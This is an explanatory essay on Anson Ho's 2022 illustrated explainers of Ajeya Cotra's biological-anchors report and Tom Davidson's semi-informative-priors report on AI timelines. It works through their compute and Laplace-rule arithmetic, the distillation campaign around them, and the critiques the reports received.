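# Anson Ho's "Grokking" explainers of two AI timelines reports

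## Why two long AI forecasts got short explainers in 2022

In June 2022 Anson Ho, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch (now Epoch AI), published two illustrated explainers of reports on AI timelines, which are estimates of when people will develop AI with a given level of capability. *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* covers a report by Ajeya Cotra, and *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* covers one by Tom Davidson. ("Grok" is programmers' slang for understanding something thoroughly.)

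Cotra and Davidson wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The same post describes its founding partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and dates its support for AI safety research from 2015. Davidson (2021) explained in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that the organisation hoped to anticipate and influence the development of advanced AI, and that he wrote the report to inform that work.

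### The two reports and their readers

Cotra worked on her report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, according to her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She released it on 18 September 2020 with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The report is about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra asked in which year an AI project might first be able to obtain enough computation to train a single model that, run in many copies, would have that kind of impact. This is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive.

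The unit for this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training Google's PaLM language model, which was new when Ho was writing, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a computer performs each second. Cotra used analogies with the human brain and its evolution to estimate how many FLOP TAI would need.

Davidson's report, published on 25 March 2021, instead forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI, in the Effective Altruism Forum post introducing the report, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than the human. He asked how likely AGI is by a given year, with 2036 as the main example, if one assumes almost nothing about how AI works and relies on how long researchers have been trying and how often comparable projects have succeeded.

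The two forecasts have different targets, which are easy to confuse. Cotra's target, TAI, is defined by AI's effect on the world, and Davidson's, AGI, by what a program can do and at what price. A program could meet Davidson's definition but sit unused in a laboratory, and a collection of narrower systems could transform the economy without meeting it. Cotra's 2020 estimate of a roughly 15% chance of TAI by 2036 is therefore not directly comparable with Davidson's central estimate of 8% for AGI by the same year.

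Cotra's report had the more visible following of the two. Ho wrote that people had, "anecdotally", already used its results in AI governance work, and he thought it had likely shaped the views of many AI safety researchers. Some evidence supports his impression. LessWrong lists later posts that link to the draft, dated from October 2020 to July 2026. One reader, commenting under Cotra's post, called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared its framework to a climate model, and rival methods to extending a line of past temperatures. The same reader thought Cotra's estimate of the required computation was much too high but used the framework with different numbers, which is a more serious use of the report than quoting its answer.

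Cotra's draft ran to over 200 pages with its appendices, and Ho wrote his explainer because he thought few people had read it in full, knew its assumptions and limitations, or had even a high-level grasp of its approach. He inferred this from the draft's length, not from a survey. He knew that others had already summarized it, and called his piece "yet another summary". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had covered the same method for lay readers in August 2021 in *Forecasting transformative AI*, one of four posts that summarized hundreds of pages of technical reports. Ho added diagrams of how the parts of Cotra's argument fit together.

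The stated goal of the second explainer is to give readers an intuition for Davidson's model "through the liberal use of diagrams", which Ho hoped would inform their own research. He doesn't complain about length there, and at the end he sends readers to a shorter blog post that Davidson had published alongside the full report. A mathematical report can also be hard to read because its key assumptions are scattered, and collecting them is a large part of an explainer's purpose. Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), written before the report was published, opens with the remark that in an ideal mathematical paper, a reader who trusts the author can stop after the introduction, while in others the reader has to dig through the whole text for the key assumptions.

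The first explainer appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 June 2022. The second is dated 13 June on Epoch's site, and Ho also posted it on both forums. Few people can have heard of Epoch by then. It was founded in April 2022, according to its impact report for that year, and launched publicly on 27 June, when Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) posted *Announcing Epoch*. The version of that announcement on Epoch's site lists Ho, who had a physics degree from the University of St Andrews, as one of seven founders, and describes the explainers as the first two in a series on quantitative forecasts of TAI. Epoch AI's staff page now lists him as a senior researcher.

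Both reports came out of Open Philanthropy, which funded Ho's organisation, Epoch. Davidson, who wrote one of them, also advised Epoch. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, records an award of $1,960,000 in June 2022, the month the explainers appeared. The grant was for general support, and nothing suggests that it was given for the explainers. Cotra and Davidson each gave Ho detailed feedback on the explainer of their own report. This probably made the explainers more accurate, since an author notices misreadings that an outsider would miss, but the explainers are not an independent verdict on the forecasts. Ho does raise doubts about whether computation is really the bottleneck and whether the brain is a sensible yardstick, mostly as questions that he leaves open.

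### Cotra's request about sharing

When Cotra posted the draft, she asked people not to spread it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and the report might well contain errors. She also warned that the numbers were still changing and that she had not fully incorporated the feedback she had received since July.

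A short summary of a forecast can hide how uncertain its inputs are, because a probability curve looks the same whether they are measurements or guesses. Cotra considered the "effective horizon length" her largest source of uncertainty. This is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse, and her range for it covered nine orders of magnitude. Someone who sees only the curve, or only the median year of 2050, doesn't learn this and can't try a different number, as a commenter on LessWrong did.

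So respecting the request means including the assumptions along with the results and giving readers a way back to the original. Ho's diagrams do both. Green boxes are inputs, red boxes are assumptions or limitations, and blue boxes are everything else. Many of the boxes link to the part of the report where Cotra or Davidson argues the point. Ho also tells readers early that Cotra's report is "still just a draft".

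A diagram is also a graphic that people can share without the surrounding text. Epoch did so within the month, when its launch post reproduced a diagram of Cotra's model with a one-line caption. That seems fairly harmless, because the diagram shows the parts of the model, and it was the dates and probabilities that were likely to mislead when repeated out of context. Cotra also gave detailed feedback on Ho's draft, which suggests she didn't object to this way of sharing her work.

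### The call for distillers

In the AI safety community, "distillation" meant rewriting existing research so that more people could understand and use it. (In machine learning, the word also means training one model on the outputs of another.) Ho called his pieces visual explanations and summaries, but they fit this definition, and they came out during a campaign for more distillation.

The campaign took much of its vocabulary from *Research Debt*, a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter in the online machine learning journal *Distill*. They argued that a field goes into debt when its researchers publish ideas without digesting them, because every later reader has to do the digesting instead. In a group of N people who all want to follow each other's work, each person spends some effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and some effort *b* on understanding each colleague's, so the total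 effort per person is roughly *a* + *bN*. Only the second term increases as the group grows, so extra work on an explanation saves many times the effort it takes if it lowers *b*. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 28 hours in total. A 200-page report takes each reader nearly seven hours at two minutes a page.

Olah and Carter wrote that a good explanation often changes the idea it explains, and can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did. They did not think a field could hand this work to less skilled people. Would-be distillers lacked a career path, places to learn, and colleagues who regarded the result as a research contribution. The journal *Distill* was an attempt to supply some of this, but it went on hiatus in July 2021. In March 2022, Lizka (2022) recommended Olah and Carter's essay to the Effective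 Altruism Forum in *Distillation and research debt*.

John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers* (2022) three weeks later. Wentworth, who does mathematical research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that many technical researchers in the field are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their results intelligible, and that even the good ones spend a lot of time on it. He gave the example of one of his own posts, which took him about two months to explain after he had the rough mathematics, and he still did not think much of the explanation. He wanted other people to take on this work. They could write up published research independently, or work as an "adjunct" to one researcher or small team and regularly write up what they were thinking. He thought the scarce skills were inventing new examples and finding the intuitive story inside a mathematical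 argument. He said people could start by simply choosing some research and explaining it.

Ho's explainers are close to what Wentworth had in mind for the independent role. They appeared two months after the call, but Ho never presents them as a response to it. He says he wrote them because Cotra's report was long and influential, and few people had read it.

Others did answer Wentworth directly. In late April the effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a distillation contest for students, with a top prize of $2,500. *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) asked for a clearer explanation of some piece of alignment research, together with a new example or application. A commenter warned that it might be easy to write something that looks good but contains subtle misunderstandings only a specialist would catch. The organiser replied that at least one judge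 would almost certainly work on alignment full time. Ho had a stronger safeguard, since the two people best placed to catch his mistakes had read his drafts. The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities. When the organiser assessed it in July, most of the benefits listed were promising students, and only a couple of lines covered the explanations themselves.

In August Julian Hazell extended Wentworth's argument beyond technical AI safety. Hazell wanted a person or small organisation to summarise the most important ideas in effective altruism soon after they appeared, perhaps in audio or video, and admitted to having trouble keeping up with the reading. That month the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also put up money for explainers aimed at the general public. *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* (2022) announced the bounties and said most winning entries would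 probably take less than half an hour to get through.

A LessWrong contributor had already criticized this approach in May, arguing that encouragement and prize money both rest on the mistaken assumption that enough people already know how to explain things well and only need a push. The critic thought that almost nobody can do it reliably, that taste matters a great deal, and that the skill is hard to learn alone, so more calls and prizes would produce a lot of mediocre explanations. Mentoring might help, but it scales poorly. The critic preferred to study what makes a good explanation work, and sketched how in a follow-up, *Exposition as science* (2022).

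Wentworth broadly agreed. He replied that his call had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but he did not think it addressed the main bottleneck. He was more hopeful about identifying good explainers, who ought to be unusually easy to spot because their work is public and even non-specialists can judge it. The main trap is that readers may think they understand when they don't, and his remedy was for them to try using what they think they have learned. With an explainer of a forecasting model, readers can test themselves by changing an assumption and predicting which way the forecast will move.

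One project did try to teach people to write distillations. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), posted on 18 August, offered a six-week programme in groups of three or four. Participants would form a view of what makes a distillation useful, write one, and then check whether their view had held up. The organisers said they were not sure what makes a distillation great. Callum McDougall, one of the two leads, had won a $500 prize in the Berkeley contest, so at least one winner stayed involved in distillation afterwards.

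A later commenter under Wentworth's post was less impressed with the resulting wave of distillations. Some were great, but many were "kinda meh", and the commenter had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. The commenter thought that writing up a paper to learn it, as people often do, is sensible for the writer, but that most of these writers are not yet skilled and their readers have to sort through the output. The commenter also pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, but the community got contests and training exercises, which do not automatically produce dedicated distillers.

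Epoch mainly measured the quantities that Cotra's forecast depends on, and earlier in 2022 it had published data on the training computation of more than 100 machine learning models. Ho drew on this research in the first explainer. When discussing Cotra's projection of how much computation people will be able to afford, he adds that Epoch had recently found an earlier OpenAI estimate of compute growth too aggressive, and he advises caution with forecasts that extend such trends.

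## How the explainer on biological anchors breaks the forecast into parts

In the version on Epoch AI's site, Ho begins with Cotra's decision to forecast compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. He gives several reasons. Training one very large model seems technically possible, and it resembles how laboratories already build their best systems. The method is also crude, and a cleverer one would produce TAI sooner, so the date when someone can afford it is a soft upper limit on when TAI arrives. Compute also seems to have been the limiting factor. Many designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them.

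Ho adds that training compute had grown 10 billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown only 44-fold since 2012. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the fastest-growing input isn't necessarily the one limiting progress. His last reason is partly convenience, because compute has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms.

### From one question to six estimates

Ho then splits the question of when TAI will arrive into two: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when someone will be able to afford that much. Trends in prices and spending help answer the second question. The first is harder, because nobody has trained such a model and there is no trend to extend. Cotra therefore used the human brain as a comparison, on the grounds that it proves general intelligence is possible.

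Ho points out two ambiguities in counting the compute that "trained" a brain. The training could have lasted one lifetime or the whole history of nervous systems, and it isn't obvious how much compute a brain uses at any moment. Each way of settling these ambiguities gives a different "biological anchor", a quantity from biology that Cotra used to estimate the compute requirement.

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (32 years), it uses 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) multiplied this figure by a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, for example, had about 10,000 human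 lifetimes of experience. She then lowered the probability for amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that if a few million dollars were enough, someone would probably have trained a transformative model by then. This left a median of 10²⁸ FLOP.

The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that the average one performed 10⁴ FLOP/s, about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. Training AlphaStar took less computation than these animals performed in one second. Cotra pointed out that if AI training were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

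The other four anchors follow less neatly from Ho's two ambiguities. They are based on how much computation a brain does per second, and estimate how much training a model of similar power would need. Ho concedes in a footnote that three of them, the neural network anchors, don't correspond to any biological process, and that a more accurate question would be how much compute it takes to train a model as good as the brain. That footnote belonged in the main text, because a reader who takes "how much compute trained the brain?" literally will get only the lifetime and evolution anchors.

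The estimate of brain speed came from Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith. Cotra summarized the reasoning in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan: each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's figure, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (she compared cameras with eyes). That gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second.

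Cotra then calculated the training requirement as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. *KP*^α is the number of data points the model needs, with *K* and α estimated from existing models. Cotra tried the formula on a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. With 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of one hour, 3 × 10⁹ parameters, *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the result is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at the price she assumed. (The printed sum has 10¹¹ parameters, but only 3 × 10⁹, which she gives just before it, produces her answer.)

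For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have about as many parameters as a current network scaled up to 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, or around 3 × 10¹⁴. For the genome anchor, she kept the same processing power but assumed only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and that researchers might do something similar. With a horizon of one to 32 years, the median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model. She also calculated that a genome-sized model of a mouse should be able to learn new games after a few million dollars' worth of training, but nobody had managed that.

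### Why horizon length matters so much

The effective horizon length, *H*, multiplies everything else in the formula, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much compute. Ho correctly defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, but he gives it one bullet point and puts the only example in a footnote. The example is a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, where the horizon might be the length of the sentence. That is near the bottom of the range, so it gives little idea of how long a horizon can get.

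Cotra's explanation to Filan is easier to follow. She asked what counts as one data point. A language model gets immediate feedback on whether it predicted a word correctly. A StarCraft program might play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and a student might work on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. The longest case is evolution, where the outcome that matters is whether an animal reproduced, and that takes years to determine.

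Cotra thought that horizons from one subjective second to several subjective years were plausible. Her argument for long horizons starts from the claim that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard training method, which adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of data, is far less efficient. She didn't expect researchers to improve it enough by hand, so they would have to train a model to be a good learner. Evolution seems to have done this for animals over many generations, each lasting months or years, so a horizon of that length is a natural first guess.

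She also gave reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good long-term results, much as adults praise children for doing homework. A model may learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played it well with a horizon of about two minutes because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

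Most real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to slightly longer ones, and so on. The effective horizon falls from 4.4 years to 15 minutes as *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Cotra had no good way to choose a value for *q*, and she thought differing intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had spoken to.

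So she divided the range into three neural network anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP. The medium horizon runs up to about 12 days, with a median of 3 × 10³⁴, and the long horizon up to 32 years, with a median of 10³⁸. Cotra told Filan that brain speed was the most important number to get right, because it affects every anchor, followed by horizon length. Horizon length is the more uncertain of the two. A later Epoch investigation, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, tentatively concluded that horizon length can't in practice be used to estimate the compute for TAI, partly because it is hard to measure.

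### When someone can afford it

Three trends determine affordability. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, which Cotra assumed would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest national economy. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* says that Cotra put less work into these trends than into the requirement, and describes its disagreement with her about them as unsurprising.

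Ho lists the trends but doesn't work through an example, so this one shows how they combine. Cotra assumed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2035, spending has doubled five times, to $32 billion, and the price of compute has halved four times, so the largest run can use 32 × 16 = 512 times as much compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The short-horizon requirement starts at 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 and halves every three years, falling to about 3 × 10²⁹ by 2035. The largest run is still slightly short at that point, but it meets the requirement before the end of the year.

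The table extends this arithmetic to the other anchors, assuming a US economy of $21 trillion in 2020 growing by 3% a year. The dates are rough, partly because the table uses only the median requirement for each anchor, while Cotra's forecast uses the whole distribution.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Requirement halves every | Median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
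| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | late 2020s |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | mid-2030s |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | early 2040s |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | mid-2040s |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | early 2060s |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | late 2070s |

(Ho's explainer has the weights of the short and long horizons the wrong way round, and some of his medians differ from these.)

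The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that TAI needs more compute than any anchor implies, in which case she assumed it would not arrive this century. Her model's probability of TAI by 2100 therefore can't exceed 90%, however cheap compute becomes.

Combining the weighted requirements with the affordability trends gives a probability of TAI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for the near term, since it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other routes to TAI.

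The weights are the most subjective part. Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she had received was about them, with some people convinced that the lifetime anchor was right and others that nothing using less compute than evolution would work. When she gave all six anchors equal weight as a check, the median barely moved, but the probability for the next five or ten years changed a lot. So the 2050 figure depends less on how she weights the anchors than the 2030 figure does.

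### Diagrams and footnotes

Ho presents the model at several levels of detail. His main diagram has the compute requirement on the left and affordability on the right. Another breaks the neural network and genome calculations into processing power and training data. Each type of anchor also has its own diagram showing which quantities depend on which. He explains each anchor in the same order, starting with an initial estimate from biology, then an adjustment for what is known about machine learning, and finally a weight.

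The diagrams also make it easier to disagree with Cotra, because someone who doubts an input can find its box and see what depends on it. But they contain few numbers, so they show that horizon length affects the forecast but not that it matters far more than most of the other inputs. Ho made them in Google Slides, which he found clunky, and asked readers to suggest a better tool.

To contrast the lifetime and evolution anchors, Ho took a drawing of the evolutionary tree and coloured red the part containing animals with neurons. The evolution anchor covers the whole red area. The lifetime anchor covers 32 years in the life of one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, which is far too small to see. The picture is the most effective explanation in the piece, because 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ look much alike and most people have no feel for the gap between them. Ho points out in a footnote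 that the area isn't proportional to compute, since some species compute far more than others.

Most of the footnotes hold detail that a newcomer can skip, such as why there is only one genome anchor but three neural network anchors. A few are more important. One gives the example of three or four words per subjective second, a term that is hard to understand without the example. Another contains the only mention of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known critic of Cotra's method. It cites Yudkowsky's essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, and a response by Karnofsky.

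### Two other summaries and the dispute with Yudkowsky

Karnofsky's 2021 summary is for people who want to know whether TAI this century is a serious possibility but don't plan to use the forecasting model themselves. He reduces it to two things that make training expensive, the size of the AI model and the type of task. He replaces the term "effective horizon length" with questions about how expensive it is for a model to try a task once and whether a long task breaks down into short ones, as an essay does if a model can write it one good sentence at a time. His chart has a line for each anchor, but he tells readers they needn't know what the lines mean. He also converts the training requirement into dollars. Training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. A lay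 reader will remember that more easily than 10³⁴ FLOP, but couldn't use the summary to reconstruct Cotra's forecast or work out how a different assumption would change it.

Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2022, is for readers who want to decide whether to believe the forecast. He built his summary of Cotra's report around the dispute with Yudkowsky. He also gets readers to try the model, and in one passage he changes the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to match his own views, dropping the genome anchor and cutting the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%. Ho's piece doesn't show the model in use like this, although his diagrams would help a reader decide which inputs to change.

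Yudkowsky objects that brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways that nobody can work out how much one needs from how much the other uses. The first AGI may well depend on methods that nobody had in 2020, in which case the amount of computation it would need with 2020 methods is irrelevant. Cotra does allow for better algorithms by steadily halving the requirement, which is a reasonable way to model gradual improvements to known methods but a poor way to model the invention of new ones. Before he turns to Yudkowsky, Alexander makes fun of defending the forecast this way. He imagines a Victorian scientist who says that one could always reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, so all that remains is to build more efficient ships. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did but offered few dates, though Alexander mentions a not entirely serious bet with the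 economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with critics of the method that anyone is unlikely to build TAI through one enormous run of trial and error, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He uses the model to decide which forecasts would be hard to defend. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve other problems. He therefore puts the chance of TAI by then at 50%, and can't see how someone would justify a figure below 25% or above 75%. He puts the chance at two in three by 2100, when even the evolution anchor's requirement is affordable. For 2036 he says at least 10%, and has little sympathy for anyone above 50%.

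This is a good answer to people who expect TAI to take centuries, because abundant compute makes very long timelines harder to defend. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, who thought the forecast was too late. If a new method could make TAI far cheaper, the cost of the expensive route doesn't rule out an early date. Karnofsky had other reasons for doubting an early date, mainly that he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach within 15 years, and that even with enough compute, developers might need longer than that to assemble the right training data.

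## How the explainer on semi-informative priors builds up from a simple rule

Davidson's forecast starts from a question that a complete outsider could ask. If people have tried and failed to build AGI for a number of years, how likely are they to succeed next year? In the version of his explainer on Epoch AI's site, Ho first gives a deliberately bad answer and then improves it in stages.

Dividing past successes by past attempts is a poor way to estimate the chance of AGI. Nobody has built AGI, so the result is zero, as it would be for anything that nobody has invented yet. Ho first corrects this with Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before dividing, so after *N*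 failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*N* + 2). Ho counts each year since 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field, as one attempt. That makes 65 failures by 2021 and a chance of 1/67, or about 1.5%, for 2022.

Ho then applies the same rule in 1956, when there were no failures on record, and it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year and 91% within ten years. This is a reason to distrust the 1.5% as well, even though it looks reasonable on its own, because only the later failures brought it down from 50%. According to Davidson, correcting the initial optimism would also lower today's forecast.

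The forecaster Nuño Sempere did not find the 1956 figures absurd. In the comments under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, he pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were very optimistic and thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's main problems in a single summer. Davidson replied that this was some reason to start with a high probability, but not one as high as 50%. Even among the best examples of fast technological progress he could find, the average time to reach the goal was over 50 years, and that list left out failed projects.

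### The four inputs

Laplace's rule has four settings that a forecaster could reasonably change, and Davidson made each of them an input. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the chance of success. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, and the trial definition specifies what counts as one attempt. When a forecaster chooses these inputs using common sense and some historical comparisons, Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior.

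Ho explains the inputs mostly with diagrams and examples, but the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/*X* and there is one virtual success. After *n* failures, the next trial has a 1/(*X* + *n*) chance of succeeding, and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The formula comes from the chance that all *m* trials fail. The next one fails with probability (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*), the one after that with probability (*X* + *n*)/(*X* + *n* + 1), and so on. Nearly everything cancels in the product, which leaves (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting this from one gives the formula.

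Davidson counted 64 failed years by the end of 2020, which left 16 years until the end of 2036. In Laplace's rule *X* is 2, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's preferred value of *X* is 300, which gives 16/379, or 4%.

The formula also shows how much the failures lower the probability in each case. Without them, Laplace's rule would give 94% for a 16-year period, so almost all of the doubt about AGI under that rule comes from the failures. With *X* at 300, the figure without any failures is 5%, and 64 years of them lower it to 4%. This leads to one of the report's more surprising conclusions, which Ho repeats, that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. Someone who puts the chance far below 5% must have thought AGI was very hard to build even before counting the failures.

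Ho illustrates virtual successes with a 1/100 chance of AGI next year. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. In general, a starting chance of 1/*X* becomes 1/(*X* + *n*/*v*) after *n* failures, where *v* is the number of virtual successes. More virtual successes mean more confidence in the original estimate of how hard AGI is, so failures change it less. Davidson chose one virtual success by asking which updates seemed sensible. With only 0.1, 50 failures would cut the chance from 1/100 to 1/600, which is a drastic change given that 50 failures were fairly likely anyway. With ten, the chance seemed to change too little. Using one virtual success also makes the first-trial probability easier to interpret, because 1/300 then means a 50% chance of success within 299 trials.

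People have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, so perhaps the start-time for counting failures should be that early. Starting in 5000 BC cuts the forecast for 2036 to about 0.2%, but only because a year in the Bronze Age then counts as much as a year in the 1990s. Davidson tried weighting each year by world population, by economic growth and by technological progress. With these weightings, the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3%. Starting in 2000, when a computer with roughly the brain's processing power first became affordable for a very large project, raises the forecast to 4.8%.

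None of these changes makes much difference as long as the first-trial probability is low. Ho conveys the structure well. In the main diagram, the first-trial probability and virtual successes produce an initial estimate, the start-time determines how many failures to update it on, and the number of remaining trials turns the updated estimate into a forecast. Ho then gives each input its own diagram. As with Cotra's model, though, the boxes don't show which input matters most, so Ho has to explain that in the text.

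### Choosing the first-trial probability

There is no record of first attempts at AGI from which to calculate a success rate, so Davidson estimated one from reference classes, which are groups of comparable past cases. He asked how often members of each class succeed over several decades, then worked backwards to the first-trial probability that would produce that rate.

He thought the most informative class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, he conservatively estimated a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. His optimistic estimate was a 50% chance within 50 years, which corresponds to 1/50. He thought anything below 1/3000 would be hard to defend.

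Technologies that have transformed work and society are rarer. Davidson assumed there have been two such transformations, allowed for faster technological progress in modern times, and got an upper limit of about 1/130 for AGI. Another class serves as a check on the method. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that might transform society, and if the model gave all of them a good chance, it would predict an implausible number of revolutions in the next decade. This suggested a limit of 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions. The best data were for notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolve about one in 170 of these each year, but Davidson considered this the least relevant class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

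He combined these by judgement into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. Ho's explainer gives the best guess as 4%, but that is the resulting forecast for 2036. The table applies the formula above to several values, counting calendar years from 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% |
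| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% |

Within Davidson's preferred range, the forecast varies by a factor of six. By comparison, halving the number of virtual successes only lowers the central estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%. The forecast therefore depends largely on the choice of reference classes, which Ho rightly calls one of the most important parts of the framework. Davidson described all his arguments from the classes as fairly weak. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, which would presumably have produced a much lower forecast.

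Sempere's most interesting criticism was that Davidson might have counted the same evidence twice when using the reference classes. Davidson lowered the starting probability because AGI is a highly ambitious goal, then lowered it again because nobody has achieved it. But perhaps people only know that the goal is so ambitious because 65 years of work haven't achieved it. Davidson replied in the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* that AGI would have counted as highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. He accepted that hindsight might still have influenced his range, in which case it was too pessimistic. This is a weakness, because anyone choosing reference classes in 2020 already knew that the first 64 years of work hadn't produced AGI.

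### What counts as a trial

Ho also objects that the answer from Laplace's rule depends on whether a trial is a year or a day. The choice matters for forecasts of the early years but hardly changes the forecast for 2036. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is, so the chance of AGI in the first year of research is 50% if a trial is a year and 12/13, or 92%, if it is a month. By the end of 2020 there had been 768 failed months, with 192 more to come by the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI in that period is 192/961, which is still 20%. Sempere noticed the same thing when he compared years with days.

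Davidson agreed about the later forecast but thought the early ones showed a flaw in the rule. In his model, the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to suit the trial's length. A chance of 1/300 in the first year becomes roughly 1/3600 in the first month, and the forecasts for both 1956 and 2036 stay the same.

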